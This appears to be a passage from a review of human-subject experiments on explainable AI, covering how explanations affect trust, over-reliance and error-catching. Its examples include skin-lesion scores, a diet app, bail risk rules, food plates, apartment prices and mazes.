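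Five groups received different introductions. One group saw no example predictions. Three groups saw two predictions each, either both confident, both unconfident, or one of each. The fifth group also saw one of each, and learned that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's output. Participants then went through 15 cases, each showing a photograph, the AI's melanoma score, a score for how reliable the prediction was, and a saliency map. They rated their trust in each prediction, its trustworthiness and its likely accuracy.

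People who learned about the limitations trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples (about 0.73 versus 0.67 on a scale from 0 to 1). The other three groups were in between and didn't differ significantly from either. People may have taken being told about the limitations as a sign of honesty, or any fuller introduction may raise trust a little, since the comparison group had seen the least. On a general questionnaire about trust in the AI, the difference was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for factors such as how trusting people had been at the start.

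Trust did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases, which isn't surprising because participants never learned the true diagnoses. They could notice when the AI's scores and the saliency map disagreed, but they could not confirm that the AI had missed a melanoma.

Ventura and colleagues found that calibration depended much more on which of five sets of cases people saw than on which introduction they got. The sets accounted for about 31% of the variation in the gap between case-by-case trust and the AI's performance, compared with about 3% for the introductions. The researchers take this as a sign that people noticed how good the predictions were. But some of the effect probably comes from the way calibration was measured. If the AI is right on 70% of one set and 90% of another, a person who answers "70%" to everything will look perfectly calibrated on the first set and badly calibrated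 on the second. The sets accounted for only about 6% of the variation in trust itself, which fits this explanation.

Participants' ratings of trust, trustworthiness and accuracy were almost interchangeable, with correlations from .87 to .93. Nobody had to make a diagnosis or decide whether to follow the AI, so the results cover only stated trust and don't show whether people who know an AI's limitations would catch more of its mistakes.

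### Empty and misleading explanations

Two older experiments examined how far trust can rise when an explanation gives people no accurate understanding of the system. *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) drew on a study of people at a library photocopier. When a researcher asked to go first with a few pages and gave no reason, 60% of people agreed. When the researcher added "because I'm in a rush", 94% agreed. When the researcher instead added "because I have to make copies", which explains nothing, 93% agreed.

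Eiband and colleagues built a mock-up of a diet app and had 30 people use it to plan meals for their "mother", who wanted to lose weight but disliked salad. The app recommended salad for lunch. Ten people saw no explanations. Ten saw real ones, for example that the app used age, weight and height to calculate nutritional needs. Ten saw empty ones, for example that the app needed these details "because they are necessary for the algorithm".

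The median rating for "I trust the algorithm and its recommendations" was 3 out of 5 with no explanation, 4 with empty explanations and 5 with real ones. On the other questions about trust, the empty and real explanations had the same median. Eight of the ten people who saw empty explanations agreed that they understood how the app had processed the data, even though those explanations contained no information about it. Two of the ten who saw no explanation agreed.

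The effect also appeared in behaviour. Nobody in the group without explanations chose the salad, but four people in each of the other groups did. This is only suggestive, because with so few people a difference as large as four against zero would occur by chance about 9% of the time. The empty explanations also had some content. One included the claim that people would get the best result with the recommended meal "since it was calculated by the algorithm". This doesn't explain how the algorithm works, but it is a claim about the salad, and the four people who chose it said they wanted the best result for the mother.

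Explanations like these don't always persuade. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to judge whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest. Some saw bogus explanations, which sounded plausible but didn't reflect the model. Fewer people followed the AI with these explanations than with none. People have their own opinions about pop songs, so an explanation may give them something to disagree with, while someone planning meals with a calorie calculator has less basis for disagreeing.

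Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), in *How do I fool you?*, studied a more dangerous case, with experts in law and criminal justice. They built a model that used race and gender, among other things, to decide whether a defendant was too risky to release on bail. They then generated a second set of rules that imitated the model's decisions but replaced race and gender with factors that experts would expect to see, such as whether the defendant had been in jail before or had failed to appear in court. The experts were 9.8 times as likely to trust the model when they saw this explanation as when they saw the model's real rules.

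The experts sensibly based their trust on whether race and gender appeared in the rules, but they reached the wrong conclusion because the explanation had removed the evidence. Unlike the diet app's users, who felt they understood a system that had given them almost no information, the experts had a detailed account of the model, but it was wrong about the one thing they were checking.

Measuring how often an explanation agrees with the model won't necessarily reveal the deception. Lakkaraju and Bastani prove this with a simple case. Suppose every person has two numbers, *x*₁ and *x*₂, that are always equal, and the model is allowed to use *x*₁ but not *x*₂. The model answers yes when *x*₂ ≥ 0, but according to the explanation it does so when *x*₁ ≥ 0. The explanation matches the model's output for every person, yet it hides the use of *x*₂. Real features are rarely identical, but approximately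 the same thing can happen whenever the permitted features together reveal the forbidden one, as address and income may reveal race.

For the same reason, people who read the false rules could do well on a prediction test, as with the bank model that rejected applicants from certain neighbourhoods but whose explanations gave low income as the reason.

### When people should trust the AI more

Explanations that raise trust can help, because people also often reject good advice. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who saw only the answers rejected 40% of the correct ones. Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019), in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, found that people significantly underestimated an image classifier's accuracy when its explanations made little sense to them, even though they had seen how it performed. People could therefore stop using a good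 system just because the way it works seems strange to them.

On this view, an explanation can be worth having even if it teaches people nothing about the model. If it reassures a nervous user enough to follow an AI that is better than she is, her decisions improve. The calculation with the 80% AI supports this, since 74% is better than 62%.

The AI in the false-trust experiment was right only half the time, so accepting wrong answers hurt people's scores as much as rejecting right ones. Suppose people accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates from an AI that was right 80% of the time. About 57% of their judgements would be correct with no explanation, 65% with two-sided explanations (arguments for and against), 68% with one-sided explanations and 69% with reasoning traces. One-sided explanations did worst at preventing over-reliance, but by these figures they would beat two-sided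 ones whenever the AI was right more than about 64% of the time. People would probably behave differently with a better AI, so this is only a rough illustration, but it shows that the best format can depend on how accurate the AI is.

The argument for raising trust works only if the AI is better than the people who use it. An explanation that only makes people more willing to follow advice would do the same for a worse AI, and the diet app's empty explanations could have accompanied any algorithm's advice. Telling people how often a good AI is right is a more direct way to get them to follow it.

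Raees and Papangelis hold that people who follow every recommendation from an accurate system are merely complying, so they are not relying on it appropriately. This is true by their definition, but a user who can't tell good advice from bad has no better policy than to follow an AI that is right 80% of the time. She can't act as a check on the AI, however, which is often the reason for having a person there.

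The penalty for each kind of error also matters. In Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game, a player who can't tell right advice from wrong only breaks even with an AI that is right 80% of the time, whether she follows 70% of its advice or 90%. A player who follows 80% of the right advice and 40% of the wrong advice earns about 1.3 cents per object. With these stakes, an explanation that helps people notice the AI's mistakes raises their earnings, but one that only increases trust does not.

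## Do results from proxy tasks carry over to real decisions?

A loan officer sees the output of the bank's model before deciding whether to approve an applicant, so she doesn't have to predict that output. Researchers who test explanations on proxy tasks assume that the explanation that works best in those tasks will also work best for her. In 2020, Buçinca and colleagues tested this assumption by running a prediction task and a decision task with the same pictures and the same two kinds of explanation.

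### The food-plate experiments

Both experiments showed participants 24 photographs of plates of food and asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients in each. A simulated AI answered 75% of the questions correctly. For half the plates, participants saw example-based explanations, which showed four other plates that the AI had classed as similar. For the other half, they saw ingredient lists, which named the main ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was wrong, the explanation contained the mistake. For instance, one list included avocados and bacon when the plate held apples and beets.

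In the proxy task, 183 people recruited online saw each plate's true fat content and predicted the AI's answer. In the decision task, 102 other people answered the question about fat themselves. Of these, 65 saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation, 19 saw only the recommendation, and 18 had no AI.

| | Proxy task: examples | Proxy task: lists | Decision task: examples | Decision task: lists |
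|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1 to 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 | 3.44 | 3.68 |
| Trusted this kind more | 58% | 42% | 35% | 65% |
| Preferred this kind | 62% | 38% | 37% | 63% |
| Accuracy, all plates | 64% | 64% | about 74% | about 73% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 40% | 41% | 63% | 48% |

People who predicted the AI's answers trusted it more when its explanations used examples than when they listed ingredients (p = .02). People who made the decisions trusted it more with ingredient lists (p = .01), but they accepted fewer of its wrong recommendations with examples (37%) than with lists (52%, p = .01).

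When the AI was right, lists did slightly better (81% against 78%), but the difference was not significant. The overall figures of 74% and 73% reflect an AI that was right three-quarters of the time. If people behaved the same way with a more accurate AI, lists would do better overall once the AI was right more than about 83% of the time.

People with no AI got 46% of the answers right, slightly worse than chance. The recommendation alone raised this to 68%, and adding explanations raised it to 74% (p = .02). But someone who accepted every recommendation without looking at the plate would have scored 75%. To beat that, people would have had to reject wrong advice more than three times as often as right advice. With examples they came close, rejecting 63% of the wrong advice and 22% of the right advice.

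Buçinca and colleagues also had 11 people, mostly graduate students, do the decision task in person while thinking aloud. Their opinions matched those from the proxy task instead. Eight preferred examples, nine said they trusted examples more, and ten found examples easier to understand. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that talking through each decision made people pay attention to the explanations, as the proxy task does.

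That may be right, but 11 people is very few. If they had no real preference, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 3 would occur about 23% of the time. Graduate students may also differ from online workers. Many of the 11 said examples made mistakes easier to spot, but they agreed with wrong recommendations more often when they had examples, the opposite of the online result.

### Testing the case against proxy tasks

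Buçinca and colleagues' argument goes roughly like this:

1. People have to think about an explanation to predict the AI's answer, but they can ignore it when they make the decision themselves.
2. People avoid mental effort when they can, and some explanations take more effort than others.
3. So an explanation can do well when people must study it and badly when they needn't.
4. In the food-plate experiments, the two tasks did favour different explanations.
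5. Therefore, results from proxy tasks may not predict results from real decisions.

Premise 1 is plausible in general but doubtful in this case. People in the proxy task knew the true fat content, so anyone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI on 75% of the plates. The actual average was 64%, so people were evidently doing something else, probably using the explanations. They would have scored higher by always giving the true answer. Hase and Bansal had kept this strategy from working in their own tests by including as many wrong outputs as right ones.

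The evidence for premise 2 comes from the proxy task, where people rated lists as slightly more demanding than examples (2.94 against 2.79 on a five-point scale). The paper reports no such ratings for the decision task, and no measure of how much people looked at the explanations there. Buçinca and colleagues suspect that people found the lists too demanding and followed the AI to avoid the effort. They add that people may have considered the AI with lists more competent because its explanations took more thought. Both guesses are reasonable, but the experiments didn't test them.

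Premise 4 rests on small differences in trust, 0.15 points in one direction and 0.24 in the other. Buçinca and colleagues analysed the experiments separately and report no test of the reversal itself. This matters less than it might, because when two independent results are significant in opposite directions, the difference between them is significant too. A rough calculation from the published statistics gives standard errors of about 0.065 and 0.098 for the two differences. The differences are 0.39 points apart, and the standard error of that gap is

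√(0.065² + 0.098²) ≈ 0.12,

so the gap is more than three standard errors wide. Buçinca and colleagues also say they repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and found the same main results significant, although they give no figures.

The reversal is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but the change of task may not fully explain it. Buçinca and colleagues recruited the two groups separately instead of randomly assigning people to a task. The decision task paid $5 and the proxy task $2. Explanations in the decision task also included the AI's recommendation, which the proxy task had to leave out. People rated their trust after every four plates in one experiment and after every twelve in the other.

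The two tasks gave more similar results for accuracy, which overall was about the same with either kind of explanation. The proxy task did not show that examples were more helpful when the AI was wrong, but its participants happened to rate examples more highly. A designer who chose examples because of those ratings would have helped users catch more mistakes, while the ratings from the decision task would have led her to choose the less helpful explanation. The experiments are therefore stronger evidence against relying on preference and trust than against using proxy tasks. This agrees with Hase and Bansal, who did not find a clear link between people's ratings and their predictions.

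The "actual" task was also simplified. Participants weren't going to eat the food, and the researchers invented the AI's mistakes. In one, the AI mistook churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce. That mistake is fairly easy to notice when the churros appear beside four plates of fries, and different mistakes could have made lists the better explanation. The experiments compared only two kinds of explanation in one setting, so they show that proxy and decision tasks can give different results, but not how often they do. To find out, researchers would have to test many explanations on both tasks and compare the rankings.

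### Predicting a model and using its advice

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) compared the two skills more directly by measuring both in the same people. Across four experiments, 3,800 people recruited online estimated apartment prices on New York's Upper West Side with help from a model.

The model predicted an apartment's price by multiplying each feature by a fixed weight and adding the results. Some people saw a version with two features, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, and others saw a version with eight features. In each group, half the people saw the weights (a clear model) and half saw only the features and the price (a black box). For all but one of the test apartments, the versions gave the same price after rounding, so only the presentation differed.

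In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and then went through twelve more, apart from a comparison group with no model. For each of the twelve, they guessed the model's price, saw it, and gave their own estimate of what the apartment had sold for. If *m* is the model's price, this gives two scores:

simulation error = |*m* − guess at the model's price|

deviation = |*m* − own estimate of the sale price|.

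People shown the clear two-feature model were much better than the others at predicting what price the model would give. But they followed its advice no more closely than people shown the eight-feature black box followed theirs (p = .5). On ordinary apartments, the model was more accurate than they were, so following it more closely would have improved their estimates.

The last two apartments were unusual. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model badly overpriced it because it added $350,000 for each bathroom. People who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not (p = .003).

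The same pattern appeared in the second experiment, in which Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues divided the prices by ten to make them more typical of the United States. In the third, people priced every apartment before they knew there was a model, and then revised their estimates. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice, which is

|final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |*m* − first estimate|.

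If someone first says $800,000, learns that the model says $1,200,000 and settles on $1,000,000, the weight given to the model's prediction is $200,000 ÷ $400,000, or 0.5. Again, people gave the clear two-feature model no more weight than the eight-feature black box. But this time, seeing the model's own weights didn't make people worse at correcting its mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked closely at each apartment.

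The fourth experiment tested that idea by warning some people that an apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Among people who weren't warned, those with a clear model again corrected the model's mistakes less, but there was no significant difference among those who were warned.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the weights overloaded people with information and distracted them from the odd layout. But the clear model in the fourth experiment had only two weights, so "overload" may overstate the effect. People may also have found the price more believable because they could see how the model reached it.

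The researchers suggest a second cause, that guessing the model's price influenced people's own estimates. In the first two experiments, people with the clear two-feature model could correctly guess that its price for the three-bathroom apartment would be high, so they had a high number in front of them when they made their own estimate. People with a black box wrongly assumed that the model would allow for the strange layout, so they guessed a lower price and their own estimates stayed lower too. If this is right, doing well on the proxy task of predicting the model made people's decisions worse. It can't be the only cause, because clear models still did harm in the fourth experiment, where people didn't guess the model's price.

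Bansal and colleagues' assembly-line game similarly showed that knowing what an AI will output is different from knowing when that output is wrong. Someone who can calculate the model's price for any apartment still has to notice that a third bathroom in a one-bedroom apartment isn't worth $350,000 to catch the model's error.

Some results from the first two experiments support prediction tests. People with the clear eight-feature model were worst at predicting the model's price, departed furthest from its advice on ordinary apartments and made the least accurate estimates of their own. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues looked for this pattern only after seeing the results, but it appeared in both experiments. A prediction test would have identified the worst presentation, though not the one that led to the best decisions.

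In a pilot study, people with the clear two-feature model gave first estimates closer to the model's price, even before they saw it. They had probably learned the model's weights from earlier apartments and begun using them. Their knowledge of the model affected their judgement, which should usually help on ordinary apartments.

Röber and colleagues' house-price experiment had the opposite mismatch. Explanations with ranges improved people's own estimates, but the prediction test alone would not have shown this.

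### When checking is worth the effort

Buçinca and colleagues suspected that people skip explanations to save effort. In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) developed this idea into a theory that people weigh the effort of checking an AI's advice against the benefit of being right. Many experiments had found that explanations don't reduce over-reliance, and Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is because checking the explanations took about as much work as doing the task.

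A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a right answer is worth *r* to someone, the AI is right with probability *p*, and checking costs her effort worth *c* but always reveals the right answer. Following the AI gives her *p* × *r* on average, while checking gives her *r* − *c*. Checking is therefore worthwhile when

*c* < (1 − *p*) × *r*.

Suppose an AI is right 80% of the time and a right answer is worth 50 cents to a participant. Checking the AI's answer gains her 10 cents on average, so she should check whenever she would do the work for less than that. She can check by using the explanation or by solving the problem herself. The explanation will therefore reduce her over-reliance only if she would want more than 10 cents to solve the problem but less than 10 cents to check the explanation.

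Vasconcelos and colleagues tested the theory by giving 731 people mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time, close to the 83.5% accuracy of people working alone in pilot studies. The explanation was the AI's path through the maze, which went through a wall when the AI was wrong.

| What the researchers varied | People | Effect on over-reliance |
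|---|---|---|
| Size of the maze, with or without a highlighted path | 340 | The path reduced it in 50 × 50 mazes, but not clearly in 10 × 10 or 25 × 25 mazes |
| Path highlighted, or written out as "left, up, right…" | 340, half of them from the study above | Lower with the highlighted path |
| How obvious the path made the AI's mistake | 286, all but 31 from the studies above | Fell to 0% when the path turned blue after crossing a wall |
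| Bonus of 1 cent or 50 cents for each correct maze | 114 | Lower with the larger bonus |

In a fifth study, 76 people put a higher monetary value on explanations when the maze was harder or the explanation was easier to read.

The theory fits these results well. Tracing the AI's highlighted path is only slightly less work than solving a small maze yourself, but much less work than solving a large one. Written directions take so much work to follow that people did no better with them than with no explanation. A larger bonus raises *r*, which makes checking worth more effort.

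The evidence that explanations help more in harder mazes is weaker. On the scale of the researchers' statistical model, the path reduced over-reliance by 1.74 in large mazes (95% interval 0.89 to 2.76), 0.92 in medium ones (−0.31 to 2.08) and 0.16 in small ones (−1.68 to 2.17). The study shows a benefit in large mazes, but the intervals overlap too much to establish that the benefit was bigger there than in medium or small ones.

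Mazes are also unusually easy to check. If a path reaches an exit without crossing a wall, the answer is right, and if it crosses a wall, the AI's reasoning is wrong. By contrast, a loan officer can confirm an explanation such as "Income is above 40" in seconds and still not know whether the applicant will repay the loan or whether the model missed something important. The blue path, which only 15 people saw, is an extreme case because drawing it requires already knowing where the AI went wrong.

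Still, the theory gives a good reason why results from proxy tasks might not carry over. Suppose 90% of people who study explanation X will spot a certain mistake by the AI, but only 30% study it during real work. For explanation Y, the figures are 60% and 80%. In a proxy task, where everyone has to study the explanation, X will reveal the mistake to 90% of people and Y to 60%. In real work, X will reveal it to 27% and Y to 48%.

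This could explain the food-plate results. People can compare a plate with four pictures at a glance, but to use a list of ingredients they have to think about how much fat each one contains. Palod and colleagues' 2026 experiment with entrance-exam problems also fits the theory. Its participants could follow a solution much more easily than find one, and they seemed to tell right answers from wrong ones better with explanations than without.

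Lack of effort is a weaker explanation for the harm from clear models in the apartment experiments. In the first two experiments, people had to think about the model to guess what price it would predict, and they still missed its mistake. Explanations can fail because people don't study them, or because what people learn from studying them is wrong for the decision.

### A questionnaire that tracked performance, slightly

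Ratings and prediction scores may be of some use as guides to performance. Silva, Schrum and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, found a relation between such measures and performance. They wrote a 30-item questionnaire on how easy an AI's explanations are to understand, use and apply to new questions. One item reads "I am able to follow the agent's decision-making process step-by-step."

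The 286 participants answered 14 multiple-choice questions about imaginary people, such as what someone would probably do next. A virtual agent suggested an answer to each question, and 5 of its 14 suggestions were wrong. Seven groups each saw a different kind of explanation, such as decision trees, similar past cases or counterfactuals, and an eighth group saw none. Researchers wrote all the explanations by hand.

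People who scored the explanations higher on the questionnaire also tended to answer more questions correctly (ρ = 0.15, p = .01). The scores therefore carry some information about accuracy, but they account for only about 2% of the variation in people's accuracy ranks (0.15² ≈ 0.02). They correlated much more strongly with stated trust (0.56).

The correlation is also across people, but a designer needs to compare explanations. On the questionnaire, counterfactuals averaged 177 out of 210 and tables of probabilities 145, a clearly significant difference. But the groups did not differ significantly in accuracy or in how often they took the agent's advice, whether it was right or wrong. With about 36 people per group, the study could have missed a modest difference in accuracy.

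The direction of the relationship is also uncertain. Participants saw the correct answer and their running score after every question and filled in the questionnaire at the end, so people who knew they had done well may have given the explanations some of the credit. More attentive people may also have understood the explanations better and answered more questions correctly. Silva and colleagues say they did not investigate cause and effect.

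### Matching the test to the use

Prediction tests suit some purposes better than others. An auditor checking how the bank's model treats different groups needs to know what the model will do, while the loan officer mainly needs to know when to doubt it. *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) proposed that researchers choose their evaluation criteria based on what people will use the explanation for.

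The researchers drew up twelve criteria and six uses, such as improving a model, assessing what it can do, making decisions with its help and auditing it. They asked 35 experts on explainable AI to rate, from 1 to 5, how important each criterion was for each use. Another 32 people, recruited online for their experience with investments, did the same for an imaginary AI that gives investment advice. The table shows the combined ratings for two of the uses.

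| Criterion | Making decisions | Auditing a model |
|---|---|---|
| Shows how certain the AI is | 4.31 | 4.06 |
| Admits the explanation's own limits | 4.24 | 4.36 |
| Is faithful to the model | 4.22 | 4.66 |
| Is easy to understand | 4.07 | 3.60 |
| Covers everything the model uses | 3.34 | 4.28 |

Completeness ranked near the bottom for decisions and near the top for audits. One expert explained that completeness matters more to someone who needs to understand the whole system, while someone making a decision needs to know when to be extra careful. Experts and laypeople largely agreed on how priorities changed between uses, but laypeople cared more about explanations tailored to them, which experts ranked second to last overall.

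Liao and colleagues suggest scoring an explanation on every criterion and weighting the scores by these ratings. They expect example-based explanations to do well for decisions, because examples are easy to understand and can show uncertainty, but badly for audits, because examples are incomplete. The weights are a rough guide at best, because they come from a small number of people imagining a situation, and Liao and colleagues warn that people's opinions may not match their behavior. People could also be wrong about which qualities will help them, since the food-plate participants trusted and preferred the explanation that left them worse at catching mistakes.

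The proposal is more useful as a way to design simplified tasks. Liao and colleagues point out that people can do well on a prediction test without learning when the AI is unsure, which is what they most need to know when making decisions. They suggest showing people an explanation and asking whether the model's output is uncertain. A quiz for the loan officer could mix ordinary applicants with seasonal workers and ask her which approvals deserve a second look. This would take no longer than a prediction test and would be closer to her job. However, Liao and colleagues have not tested whether people who score well on such a quiz make better decisions.
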